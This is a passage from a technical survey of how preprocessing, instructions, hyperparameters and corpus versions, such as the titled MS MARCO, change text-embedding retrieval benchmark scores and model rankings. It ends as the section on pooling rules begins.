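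Rankings can also flip within a plausible range of hyperparameter values. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) compared a new loss with the standard one at several values of the temperature, which controls how strongly training concentrates on the most confusable wrong answers. The new loss did better in almost every comparison, but in one retrieval setting the standard loss did better at a temperature of 0.7. The effect of one hyperparameter can also depend on another. *U-MARVEL* (2025), a study of embeddings for text and images, found that larger batches help little unless the learning rate rises with them. An experiment that changes only the batch size can therefore underestimate the benefit of larger batches.

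A full hyperparameter search for every model and every loss takes a lot of compute. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026) compares rerankers, which score a query and a document together instead of embedding them separately. It searched for the best learning rate and batch size on one small and one medium-sized model, then applied the results to all models of similar size. For the small models, it chose between two learning rates with about the same average result by taking the one that varied less across seeds. This approach is fairer than using one rate for every model, but it assumes that the best settings depend mainly on size. The search also used only one of the training losses being compared, so the settings were not tuned for the others.

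There is some evidence that the learning rate matters less than these cases suggest. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained a small BERT model for retrieval at rates from about 0.0000003 to 0.00002, a 64-fold range. For a given amount of training data, every rate led to almost the same minimum loss on the evaluation data. Lowering the rate mainly made training take longer to reach that minimum. The result covers one small model and fairly low rates, and it concerns the loss rather than a ranking metric such as nDCG@10. It also depends on letting each run continue to its own best point. After a fixed number of steps, the loss was much more sensitive to the rate, so a comparison that gives every method the same number of steps can still favour the one whose learning rate suits that schedule.

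## How does preparing the text differently change the result?

Pre-processing is whatever researchers do to a text before a model receives it. They may put the title in front, cut off the end of a long document, change capitals to lower case or remove extra spaces. These steps are easy to overlook because many researchers download data files that somebody else has already prepared. For several years, two versions of MS MARCO, the field's main source of training data for search, circulated under the same name.

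### Two versions of MS MARCO

The official MS MARCO passages have no titles. Lassance and Clinchant (2023), in *The tale of two MS MARCO*, found that other researchers were using an unofficial version in which most passages have titles. To their knowledge, this version first appeared with RocketQA, a 2020 method for training dense retrieval models. The RocketQA paper had more than 200 citations by the time they wrote, but it doesn't explain where the titles came from.

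The titled version spread through shared code. Luyu Gao and Jamie Callan used it in *Unsupervised Corpus Aware Language Model Pre-training for Dense Passage Retrieval* (2021), which introduced the coCondenser model and stated that the corpus came from RocketQA's code release. *Tevatron* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presented a toolkit for training and running dense retrieval models. A single command downloads and formats its copy of the MS MARCO training data. Each passage in the data template has an identifier, a title and a text, which looks normal unless you know that the official passages are untitled. The paper reports MS MARCO scores between 0.316 and 0.382 MRR@10 without mentioning that the titles are an addition. A second toolkit, OpenMatch, spread the same data. Its tutorial, *Training & Evaluating a Dense Retrieval Model on MS MARCO*, tells users to download RocketQA's files and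 merge the titles with the passages.

The Tevatron paper had 21 citations when Lassance and Clinchant submitted theirs, and most of the citing papers did not warn readers about the corpus. Most of them would then compare their results with models such as TAS-B, ColBERTv2 and SPLADE++, whose developers had used the official passages. Lassance and Clinchant helped to develop SPLADE++, so they had a stake in the matter. Some users noticed the problem when they failed to reproduce scores, and discussed it on Tevatron's issue tracker. But the problem could also go unnoticed when a reproduction succeeded, as when Tevatron's developers reproduced coCondenser's result using titles, which the original had also used.

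*Tevatron 2.0* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that dozens of published works have used the toolkit. The toolkit's new data format replaces the separate title and text fields with one field for a document's whole text. That suits a toolkit that now also handles images and video, but users can't tell from the field names whether a dataset includes titles.

### Why a title can give away the answer

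One MS MARCO development query is "what is project charter in project management". The passage that the editors marked as relevant explains that a project charter is a "single, consolidated source of information about the project", and it already contains most of the query's words. The unofficial version puts the title "What Is a Project Charter?" in front of it. This title is almost the same as the query, so a model can find the passage from the title alone.

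Titles also help separate the marked passage from others that contain the same words. For the query "what year was the maastricht treaty", 101 passages contain both "Maastricht" and "treaty", but only eight, including the marked passage, have the Maastricht treaty in their title.

A real search engine would use titles, but they are a problem in MS MARCO because of how Microsoft built the collection. Bing picked every passage for one of the million queries, possibly a test query. Each web page contributes only 2.8 passages on average, whereas a real system would have to choose among many more. So once a title has led the model to the right page, finding the right passage there is much easier than it would be in a real search. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) explains that this is why the organisers of the track, an annual evaluation that uses MS MARCO data, had to forbid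 participants from using the links between passages and their pages.

Having a title at all is also a hint. Only 64.5% of the passages have one, partly because the same passage can appear on several pages and there is then no way to tell which title belongs to it. If titles had nothing to do with relevance, about 64.5% of the development queries would have a marked passage with a title. The actual figure is 73.4%. Since nearly all queries have just one marked passage, a titled passage is about one and a half times as likely to be the marked one as an untitled passage:

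$$\frac{0.734/0.645}{0.266/0.355} \approx 1.5$$

### The same models trained with and without titles

To measure the effect, Lassance and Clinchant trained each of their models twice, changing only the corpus. The models included a dense retrieval model and SPLADE, which gives a text a weight for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, including related words that the text doesn't contain. Most of the weights are zero, so researchers call this kind of method learned sparse retrieval.

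The table gives MRR@10 for the MS MARCO development queries and nDCG@10 for the other tests, all multiplied by 100. The TREC tests use the same passages as MS MARCO, but professional assessors judged the results without looking at titles.

| Model and corpus | MS MARCO development | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | BEIR (13 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, official | 33.8 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 39.4 |
| Dense, with titles | 35.3 | 66.0 | 63.1 | 38.2 |
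| SPLADE, official | 37.7 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 44.8 |
| SPLADE, with titles | 38.5 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 45.3 |

Adding titles raised the dense model's development score by 1.5 points, a gain that could be mistaken for the effect of a new method. TAS-B, a well-known model from 2021, improved on an earlier training technique by about as much, from 32.6 to 34.0. But on TREC 2020, the dense model scored 4 points lower with titles. If titles simply helped a model recognise good passages, they should have raised that score too.

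Rerankers show a similar pattern. Adding titles raised the development scores of two rerankers by 0.9 to 1.4 points, while their TREC scores changed by −2.7 to +0.1 points.

The evidence that using titles hurts results is weaker than the evidence that the gain on the development set doesn't carry over. The TREC query sets are small, and SPLADE's losses on them were not statistically significant, although the dense model's 4-point loss was. Part of the loss could also come from the relevance judgements, because TREC participants were not allowed to use titles. A model that uses them may find good passages that no assessor saw, and get no credit for them.

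Lassance and Clinchant then asked which part of the titled corpus made the difference. They made two more versions of the passages. One has only a separator token, which normally stands between title and text, in front of each passage. The other also has the word "TITLE" in front of passages that have a title, but leaves out the title itself. They trained SPLADE on each of the four versions and tested each model on all four. The columns below show the training version, the rows show the test version, and the scores are MRR@10 on the development queries.

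| Tested on | Trained on official | Trained with separator | Trained with "TITLE" marker | Trained with full titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official passages | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| Separator | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| "TITLE" marker | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| Full titles | 36.9 | 37.0 | 36.8 | 38.5 |

The model trained and tested with the "TITLE" marker scored 37.6, no better than the official version. Although having a title is a statistical hint, SPLADE apparently gained nothing from it; the improvement came from the words in the titles.

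The table also shows that scores drop when training and test text don't match. Adding titles at test time lowers the score of the model trained on official passages from 37.7 to 36.9. Removing titles at test time lowers the score of the model trained with them from 38.5 to 36.8, so someone who downloads that model and tests it on the official passages won't reproduce its published score.

These two models used the same method, but the gap between them depends on which version of the corpus each is tested on. The model trained with titles leads by 0.8 points when each model is tested on the version it was trained on, and by 1.6 when both are tested with titles. It trails by 0.9 when both are tested on the official passages. For a fair comparison, the models would need to share a training corpus as well as a test corpus, because either test corpus favours the model trained on it.

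Even the separator between title and body affected SPLADE's results, and learning to use it probably explains a gain that seemed to come from training with titles. In the first experiment, the model trained with titles averaged 45.3 on BEIR, compared with 44.8 for the official model, but only the titled model had received the separator in the BEIR documents. When Lassance and Clinchant trained SPLADE with the separator and no titles, it averaged 45.7.

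### What happens when titles are left out?

On some benchmarks, titles are a normal part of the text, and leaving them out causes the opposite problem. Sanchez and Dehnad (2026), in *The Commercial Tax*, measured this on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several linked Wikipedia passages. One question asks for the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of Scanderbeg. To answer it, a system needs passages on the opera, its composer Vivaldi, and the Rialto Bridge in Venice. The first passage is titled "Scanderbeg (opera)", which makes it much easier to connect with the question.

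Sanchez and Dehnad ran 13 embedding models through the same evaluation code, with 1,000 questions and a fixed collection of 11,656 passages. Their main metric was Recall@5, the average share of the needed passages that appear in the first five results. They tested ten of the models both with and without titles.

| Model | Title and text | Text only | Gain from titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| nv-embedqa-e5-v5 | 57.69 | 52.96 | 4.73 |
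| Llama-Nemotron-Embed-1B-v2 | 63.73 | 59.81 | 3.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-1B | 64.32 | 60.86 | 3.46 |
| voyage-3.5 | 54.08 | 51.17 | 2.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | 69.79 | 67.25 | 2.54 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 69.55 | 67.09 | 2.46 |
| Cohere Embed v4 | 60.21 | 57.92 | 2.29 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 55.38 | 53.48 | 1.89 |
| Gemini embedding-001 | 67.24 | 65.78 | 1.46 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 59.48 | 58.69 | 0.79 |

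Nine of the ten models did significantly worse without titles, losing between 1.46 and 4.73 points. The tenth, text-embedding-3-large, had a loss that could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 1.71 points.

Because the losses differ across models, the text format can change the ranking even when every model gets the same format. nv-embedqa-e5-v5 leads text-embedding-3-small by 2.3 points with titles but trails it by 0.5 without them. Cohere Embed v4 and text-embedding-3-large also swap order.

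Mixing the formats is worse, as Sanchez and Dehnad found from their own mistake. They tested whether models with a commercial licence can compete with NV-Embed-v2, a standard research model that isn't licensed for commercial use. In an earlier version, they accidentally embedded the passages without titles for NV-Embed-v2 and with titles for every other model. By the scores in the table, this mismatch gives Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, the best commercial model, a lead of 2.7 points. The lead shrinks to 0.24 points if both models get titles and 0.16 if neither does. Almost the whole lead came from one line of code, and Sanchez and Dehnad had to change their headline from "exceeds" to "matches".

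They noticed the error only when they reran the models to calculate confidence intervals. For three other models, they had stored embeddings from earlier work. To confirm which format these used, they re-embedded 120 of the passages in both formats and compared the results with the stored vectors. The version with titles matched at a cosine similarity of 1.0000 every time, while the median for the version without titles was between 0.963 and 0.989. Anyone with the stored vectors can run this check with little compute, and it catches a difference that is hard to see in an average score.

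These numbers come from a single small collection. In the whole of Wikipedia, many more passages would have identical or similar titles, so the effect of including titles might be larger or smaller there.

### When is a title legitimate input?

Including titles has been standard in Wikipedia search since *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin et al., 2020) put the article's title in front of every passage. A passage from the middle of an article may refer to its subject only as "he" or "the bridge", and the title identifies that subject. MuSiQue supplies titles with its passages, and the other published scores that Sanchez and Dehnad compare against were obtained under the same protocol. Titles give a model an advantage over its competitors only if the competitors are run without them.

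In the original MS MARCO, titles are not part of the official data, some passages have none, and having one is related to being the right answer. The organisers later showed that this problem came from the collection rather than from titles themselves. For the second version, described in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025), they gathered 11.9 million web pages and used an algorithm to select promising passages from each page without reference to any query. This produced 138 million passages, an average of 11.6 per page. Participants may now use information from the page when they rank its passages, because a passage's presence in the collection no longer means that Bing once chose it for a query.

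### Cutting or splitting long documents

Adding a title changes a document by only a few words, but truncation can remove most of it. Truncation hardly matters on MS MARCO, where passages average about 60 words according to Ma and colleagues. BEIR also contains news articles, scientific abstracts and long arguments, and many models cannot process the longer ones in full.

One solution, known as FirstP, is to embed only the first part of the document, up to the model's limit, and ignore the rest. The other, MaxP, is to split the document into passages and embed each one. The document's score is then the score of its best passage:

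$$s(q,d) = \max_i \; q \cdot p_i$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the query and $p_i$ is the embedding of passage $i$ of document $d$. The passages usually overlap. With windows of ten sentences that move forward five at a time, a document of 30 sentences becomes five passages: sentences 1 to 10, 6 to 15, 11 to 20, 16 to 25 and 21 to 30. The evaluator must compute and store five vectors where FirstP needs one. A long document also has more chances to match the query, which helps if the answer is near the end but can produce accidental matches.

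Kamalloo and colleagues compared FirstP with sentence windows on all 18 BEIR datasets, using TAS-B. The average nDCG@10 was 0.414 with FirstP, 0.422 with ten-sentence windows and 0.424 with eight-sentence windows that move forward four sentences at a time. The eight-sentence windows raised the score on 12 datasets, left it unchanged to three decimals on three and lowered it slightly on the other three.

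| Dataset | FirstP | MaxP (8 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 0.163 | 0.222 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.428 | 0.461 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| Quora (short questions) | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| FiQA-2018 (finance) | 0.300 | 0.296 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.414 | 0.424 |

A one-point average gain is small, and nearly a third of it comes from Touché-2020, which has only 49 queries. The paper therefore calls FirstP "good enough" for future models if everyone uses it. That makes sense for comparisons, but one point is also about the size of many published improvements. The paper's main comparison lists TAS-B at 0.424, its score with split documents. Comparing this number with another model's score on truncated documents gives TAS-B an advantage of about one point. For anyone searching long arguments, the six-point gain on Touché-2020 is more informative than the average.

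### Spaces at the end of a document

Text differences that a reader can't see can also change an embedding. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026) added BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult search tasks such as finding a theorem that would help to solve a given mathematical problem, to Pyserini, a widely used toolkit for search experiments. They embedded one of the mathematics documents with a model called Diver-Retriever-4B, once in Pyserini and once with the original Diver code. The two embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. When they removed the whitespace at the end of the document in Pyserini only, the similarity fell to 0.8700, and the angle between the vectors grew from about 1 degree to about 30.

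This example shows that a harmless-looking cleaning step can change an embedding substantially, but it is a single document chosen as an illustration, and the paper does not measure how much trimming whitespace would change the model's score. Its reproduced results for Diver and three other baselines were within 0.3 points of the published ones, so two implementations can agree closely when they treat the text in the same way.

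Whether a change to the text affects the result depends partly on the tokenizer. As *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) explains, the WordPiece tokenizers of BERT-based models strip surrounding whitespace, so the model receives the same tokens with or without it. Other tokenizers keep it. Companies that sell access to embedding models generally don't document how they preprocess text, although Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 appeared to normalize whitespace in the paper's tests.

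Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also found that eight of BRIGHT's twelve tasks include documents with fewer than five tokens. In the robotics task, these make up 36.5% of the collection, and 3.6% of its documents have no tokens at all, typically because they consist of whitespace. BM25 can never match an empty document to a query, but an embedding model may still give it a vector, so it can appear in the results. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues recommend cleaning the documents before splitting them into passages. If only some researchers do this, they will search a different collection from everyone else.

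### Capital letters and punctuation

BERT, the model behind many retrieval systems, comes in a cased version that distinguishes "Apple" from "apple" and an uncased version that converts all text to lower case. In *To Case or Not to Case*, Lionis, Ju and colleagues (2026) trained SPLADE on both. The uncased model scored 35.8 MRR@10 on the MS MARCO development queries, and the cased model scored 31.7. When they trained the cased model again with all text in lower case, it scored 35.4, so most of the original 4.1-point difference came from not lowercasing the text.

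Most MS MARCO queries are already lowercase, while the passages have ordinary capitals. SPLADE compares texts through the entries in its vocabulary, and in the cased version "Apple" and "apple" are separate entries. A passage containing "Apple" may therefore fail to match a query containing "apple" unless the model learns to connect the two. With lowercased input, the cased model hardly used the capitalized entries and behaved much like an uncased one.

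The effect was smaller on the 13 BEIR datasets in the study. The cased BERT model averaged 46.0 without lowercasing and 48.2 with it, against 49.5 for the uncased model. The paper also gives results for DistilBERT, a smaller model, but the uncased version's BEIR average is unreliable because it includes a score of 67.93 on Touché-2020, where every other SPLADE model in the study scores about 20. The same number appears one row up, for TREC-COVID, so it looks like a copying error. Replacing it with 20 would cut uncased DistilBERT's lead over the cased version without lowercasing from 6.9 points to about 3.3.

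These results matter for comparisons between generations of models, because newer base models such as ModernBERT come only in a cased version. If a researcher trains SPLADE on one of these models without lowercasing the text and compares it with SPLADE trained on the older uncased BERT, the newer model may look several points worse than it is. Lowercasing the text would then produce a large gain, and a researcher who made another change at the same time could easily credit the gain to that change.

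Dense models don't match texts entry by entry, so the result may not carry over to them in full, but text preparation can still affect them. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well embedding models find existing fact-checks for edited claims. Changing only the capitalization clearly hurt models with case-sensitive tokenizers, such as all-distilroberta-v1 and models based on T5, and made little or no difference to those with case-insensitive ones. The paper suggests normalizing case when capitals carry no useful information. Unlike Lionis and colleagues, the researchers changed the text after training, so their result shows how a trained model performs on unfamiliar input. A model trained on text with the same mix of capitals might do better.

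Punctuation probably matters less than wording. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examined models that find images matching a written query. Most ranked the images identically for upper and lower case because they normalize case internally. Small edits such as typos and changed punctuation altered the rankings, but much less than synonyms or paraphrases did. This is only indirect evidence about the size of the effect on a text embedding benchmark, because the models learned from image captions and the study measured how much the results overlapped before and after each edit.

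## How much does the instruction given to the model change its score?

A model that takes an instruction embeds it together with the text, so the instruction affects the vector. For example, a BGE model should receive the search query "what is project charter in project management" with "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" in front of it.

The model needs the instruction at test time because its developers used it in training. Training moves each query's vector towards the vector of the right passage, and if every training query starts with the same prefix, such as E5's "query:", the weights adapt to inputs of that form. Each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it, so leaving out the prefix changes the vectors of all the remaining words. Instructions also let one model do several jobs. Someone who enters the question about project charters may want to find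 either a passage that answers it or other people who asked the same thing, and only the instruction indicates which.

Evaluation software doesn't always add the instruction automatically. *Training with Prompts*, a guide from the widely used Sentence Transformers library, strongly recommends that developers who train with prompts (another word for instructions) save them in the model's configuration file. A user can then select the right one by name. If the developers mention the instruction only in the model's description, an evaluator can easily miss it, and the software will still return vectors without an error.

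### Why MTEB's maintainers couldn't reproduce reported scores

MTEB's leaderboard used to collect the scores that developers published on their own models' web pages. The maintainers later replaced these with a central collection of results that other people can check, and in the process they found that they could not reproduce some of the reported scores. Chung and colleagues list six causes. Two are unnormalized vectors and models that encode in several stages. The other four concern instructions or settings that do the same job, because developers follow different conventions:

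| Model | What the evaluator has to supply |
|---|---|
| E5 | "query:" before each query and "passage:" before each passage |
| NV-Embed | An instruction before queries only |
| Nomic's models | A different prefix for each type of task |
| jina-v3 | The name of the task, which loads a small set of extra weights |

In jina-v3, the extra weights (called an adapter) partly serve the purpose of an instruction. *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (2025) similarly gives part of the network separate weights for each task, which increased the gain on retrieval datasets from 3.27 to 5.21 with the same instructions and training data. Companies that sell embeddings often provide a similar setting. Customers of Cohere and Google, for example, specify whether a text is a query or a document, and the company embeds it accordingly. An evaluator who omits this setting gets a worse vector for the same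 text.

The BGE models did badly on MTEB until its maintainers added support for prefixes, which shows how much a score can depend on the instruction. Chung and colleagues call the earlier loss significant but give no figures. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which developed BGE, knew that its models relied on the instruction. According to BAAI's description page for *bge large en v1.5*, it released version 1.5 partly to improve retrieval without an instruction.

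MTEB now keeps an implementation of each model. According to the *Models* page of its documentation, this lets others run the model with the same prompts and other settings. That makes a score easier to reproduce, but the model's developers still choose the wording of the prompts.

### Leaving the instruction out or changing its wording

Leaving out the instruction can change a model's score much more than rewording it. In their test on linked Wikipedia passages, Sanchez and Dehnad ran NV-Embed-v2 with three differently worded instructions and with none. With the instructions, the model found 69.42%, 69.53% and 69.55% of the needed passages in the first five results. Without one, it found 66.90%, a drop of up to 2.65 points.

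Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored between 48.3 and 59.9 depending on the instruction, a difference of 11.6 points. It ranks seventh of the 13 models in the study with the higher score and would rank last with the lower one. BGE-M3, whose documentation says it needs no instruction, improved only from 54.22 to 54.93 when given one.

Sanchez and Dehnad kept each model's best result. This favours models with more attempts, just as extra hyperparameter trials do, so they published the number of attempts. NV-Embed-v2 had four and Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, the commercial model that matched it, had one. If they had run NV-Embed-v2 only without an instruction, Nemotron's lead would have been 2.9 points instead of 0.24, and they could have reported that a commercial model had clearly overtaken the research model. That result would have suited them, because they are building retrieval systems to sell.

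### Forty wordings for each task

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested the effect of instruction wording more systematically, with six models and 11 MTEB datasets. The models were Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a small KaLM model and three sizes of BGE. Three of the datasets test retrieval, three classification, three sentence similarity and two clustering.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had three language models each write 15 instructions per dataset, based on the task's name, description and language. Removing near-duplicates left 38 to 45 instructions per dataset, averaging about eight words each. They then ran every embedding model with every instruction and compared the results with the score on MTEB, which comes from a single default instruction.

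They measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

The median coefficient of variation for each model was between 2 and 6%. For a model that averages 0.60, that is a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.6 points, about as large as many published improvements. Some combinations of model and dataset were far more sensitive, and for the BGE models the coefficient reached 30 to 45%.

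The table illustrates these percentages with the best and worst instructions. "Default" is the instruction that MTEB uses for that model. For BGE, this is the search instruction quoted above, even on datasets unrelated to search.

| Dataset and model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Touché-2020 (argument search), bge-small | 0.009, long instruction naming the Touché task | 0.576, default |
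| Touché-2020, KaLM | 0.218, long instruction naming the Touché task | 0.644, "Retrieval query:" |
| FEVER (fact checking), bge-large | 0.309, "Text representation for retrieval:" | 0.873, default |
| STS22 (news similarity), bge-base | 0.466, default | 0.678, instruction to assess a pair of news articles |
| Tweet sentiment, bge-base | 0.417, default | 0.518, "Label this example:" |
| StackExchange titles (clustering), KaLM | 0.556, "Group similar texts:" | 0.777, "Cluster these StackExchange titles:" |

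These results follow no obvious rule. KaLM did best with a specific instruction when clustering forum titles and with a two-word instruction when searching for arguments. BGE's search instruction was the best choice for argument search at all three model sizes and the worst for tweet sentiment at two or more of them, which makes sense because classifying sentiment isn't a search task. But the same instruction was also the worst for news similarity and the best on the other two similarity datasets, so a mismatch between instruction and task can't be the whole explanation.

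In several cases, the default instruction understated a model's performance, which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call prompt deflation. The BGE models' published scores on tweet sentiment, news similarity and a dataset of Amazon reviews were near the bottom of the range of scores from other instructions, and sometimes far below that range. The opposite, prompt inflation, occurred for Qwen3 on MIRACL, a Wikipedia search dataset. Qwen3's scores with different instructions formed two clusters, and the published score was in the smaller, higher one. Most models' published scores were above the median of their own range more often than not.

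Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this pattern to p-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. They add that a developer can do this unintentionally by reporting the instruction that worked best during development. But a model's default instruction will also tend to beat the median even if nobody compared alternatives, because a model should do best with the instruction its developers used in training. Scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

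The study is also limited to English data and to models with at most 0.6 billion parameters, although the 11.6-point range for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B suggests that larger models can be sensitive as well. Language models wrote the instructions, and some contain the language code "eng" or the official name of a competition, which few users would type. One author checked 100 of the instructions and accepted all of them. For the BGE models, the authors also wrote ten instructions per task and found similar results in most cases. Plausible wording can also cause large losses. The instruction "Text representation for retrieval:" lowered bge-large's score on fact checking by 56 points.

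### Can a developer climb the leaderboard by choosing an instruction?

To see how much the choice of instruction affects rankings, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ranked the six models by Borda count, a voting method that MTEB also uses. A model earns one point for every model it beats on each dataset, and its points are combined across datasets. With the default instructions, KaLM and Qwen3 took the top two places, multilingual-e5-large came third, and the BGE models came last.

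They then let one model use its best instruction on each dataset while the others kept their defaults. A developer could do the same on MTEB, which lets contributors set their own models' instructions. In this test, bge-large rose from fifth place to third and overtook multilingual-e5-large.

In a much more extreme test, one model got its best instructions and all the others got their worst. Any of the six models could then reach first place, including bge-small, which normally came last. Contributors to a public leaderboard can't do this, because they don't control the instructions for competing models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present the test as an upper limit on how far instructions can move a ranking.

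They also estimated how stable these results are by repeating the ranking 1,000 times with randomly resampled datasets and instructions. The table gives each model's average rank.

| Model | All defaults | Own best, others default | Own best, others worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 3.01 | 3.01 | 1.01 |
| bge-large | 4.05 | 3.90 | 1.06 |
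| bge-base | 5.35 | 4.38 | 1.14 |
| bge-small | 5.58 | 4.24 | 1.17 |

bge-large's rise from fifth to third looks fragile here. On average it started fourth and gained only 0.15 of a rank, and it stayed behind multilingual-e5-large. The two smaller BGE models gained about one place each, mostly by overtaking other BGE models, and the top three did not move. A developer who optimizes only their own instruction can therefore overtake a close competitor, but this experiment gives little reason to think they could reach the top from far behind.

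The extreme test is less artificial for research papers than for leaderboards, because a team that presents a new model often runs the older models itself and so chooses the instructions for every model. The team is unlikely to look for the worst instructions on purpose, but it may spend weeks on the wording for its own model and run an older one with a generic instruction or none. Some of the new model's lead will then come from this difference in instructions.

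### Does a better score mean that the instruction worked?

*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best instructions are the ones that describe the task well, using eight models of up to 8 billion parameters and about 50 instructions. Some instructions described the task, some described a different task such as clustering, and one was a string of random keystrokes. The models had to match science questions with their answers and English sentences with their translations into eight languages.

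Relevant instructions scored higher as a group than irrelevant ones, and the difference was significant for seven of the eight models on the science questions and for all eight on translation. But irrelevant instructions often scored just as well. If relevance determined the score, ten relevant instructions would fill the top ten places. On the science questions, relevant instructions filled only 14 to 57% of the equivalent top places, depending on the model. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models on this dataset, the random keystrokes were among the top-scoring instructions.

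To find out why, Myntti and colleagues measured how far each instruction moves a query's embedding. If $e(Q)$ is the embedding of the query alone and $e(PQ)$ its embedding with instruction $P$ in front, the displacement is

$$1 - \cos\big(e(Q),\, e(PQ)\big)$$

On the science questions, seven of the eight models tended to score better with instructions that moved the query embedding less, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.85.

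Myntti and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are partly responsible. In a typical test collection, the texts most similar to a question are its possible answers, so a model can find the right one by general similarity, without the instruction. They therefore added a paraphrase of each question to the collection. The paraphrase is more similar to the question than the answer is, but it is the wrong result for a model instructed to find answers.

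On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right paragraph first for 72.4% of the questions. When paraphrases of the questions were added to the collection, this fell to 1.4%. Adding the same number of unrelated questions lowered it only to 68.5%, so the larger collection explains little of the drop. After fine-tuning on examples in which a paraphrase counted as a wrong answer, the model scored 47.0% with the paraphrases and 70.6% without them.

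Some models handled paraphrases well in translation. At its best, multilingual-e5-large-instruct found the right sentence 99.4% of the time without paraphrases and 95.4% with them. The study covers only two kinds of task, and few real collections contain a paraphrase of every query. Still, it weakens the common reading that a model follows instructions better if a new instruction raises its benchmark score. A two-point gain may simply mean that the new wording interferes less with the query.

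### Rewording the test questions

Scores can also depend on the wording of the benchmark's own texts. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, used the language model Gemma 3 27B to paraphrase these texts just before each test. They covered 20 MTEB datasets in 25 languages and ran each test six times with new paraphrases. For retrieval they paraphrased only the queries, because the document collections were too long. They did not reword the instructions and used each model's own where it had one, though they note that some models might do better with custom instructions.

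Across seven types of English task, five embedding models lost an average of 2.72 points. The loss was 5.8 points for classifying bank customers' questions, 3.9 for sentence similarity and 1.3 for the one English retrieval dataset. On the multilingual datasets, the average loss was 1.21 points.

The five models kept the same order on the English average, but some leads shrank. On sentence similarity, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's lead over e5-mistral-7b-instruct went from 3.5 points with the original texts to 1.1 with the paraphrases. On STS12, one of the nine similarity datasets, Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from first place to third.

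Frank and Afli suggest that models may have overfitted to MTEB and rely on particular words instead of meaning. Imperfect paraphrases could also explain part of the loss, because the correct answers were set for the original texts. If a paraphrase makes two sentences slightly less alike, a model that correctly scores them as less similar will disagree with the old human rating and lose points. People who compared originals and paraphrases in eight languages rated their similarity 4.05 out of 5 on average, but nobody did this for English, where the losses were largest. In a small trial with three paraphrasing models, the one that changed the most words also caused the largest losses for four of the five embedding models, which fits both explanations.

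### When is choosing a good instruction fair?

Developers can reasonably defend picking a favourable instruction, because people use these models that way. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen acknowledge that users can gain up to 10 points by trying a few instructions, with almost no effort. On the tweet sentiment dataset, MTEB's default instruction for Qwen3, KaLM and multilingual-e5-large is "Classify user passages.", which doesn't mention sentiment. A user sorting tweets by sentiment would mention it. With an instruction that mentions sentiment analysis, multilingual-e5-large scored 0.645, compared with 0.485 for one that only asks for "the class". The higher score is probably closer to what a user would get.

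A gain from choosing a better instruction is legitimate if a user could have arrived at the same instruction, either from a description of the task or by testing a few options on their own labelled examples. This isn't the case if the developer tried 40 instructions on the benchmark's test data and kept the highest-scoring one, because some of its lead will be luck and a user with a new task has no test answers to choose by. The developer also has to publish the exact wording so that others can use the model in the same way.

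Even a legitimately chosen instruction can create an apparent gain if the instructions for the competing models were chosen less carefully. Giving every model the same instruction doesn't solve this when the models were trained with different ones. A team can instead use each older model's documented instruction, or try the same number of instructions on every model. If it tries more on some models than on others, it can at least publish the numbers, as Sanchez and Dehnad did. It can also accept a disadvantage. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) evaluates a method that puts both an instruction and worked examples before the text. The paper reuses examples that another team had selected for its own model, bge-en-icl, and points out that they might not suit the new method. If the new method still scores higher, the choice of examples is unlikely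 to be the reason.

What counts as normal use also depends on the model. Developers who advertise a model as accepting any instruction should expect users to write their own, so the typical score across many sensible wordings is more informative than the best one. For a model with one fixed prefix, normal use means the documented wording, so bge-small's score of 0.009 on argument search is irrelevant to anyone who follows the documentation. Its poor result on tweet sentiment is still relevant, because the leaderboard score itself came from using an instruction for searching passages.

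## What do pooling, normalization and numerical precision change?

Two evaluators can give the same model the same text and instruction and still get different scores. The model returns one vector per token, and the evaluation code has to combine these vectors into an embedding for each text, compare the embeddings and search through them. Each step can reasonably be done in several ways.

### Three pooling rules on one text

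Call the vectors of a text's $n$ tokens $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The three most common pooling rules are

$$e_{\text{first}} = h_1, \qquad e_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad e_{\text{last}} = h_n$$

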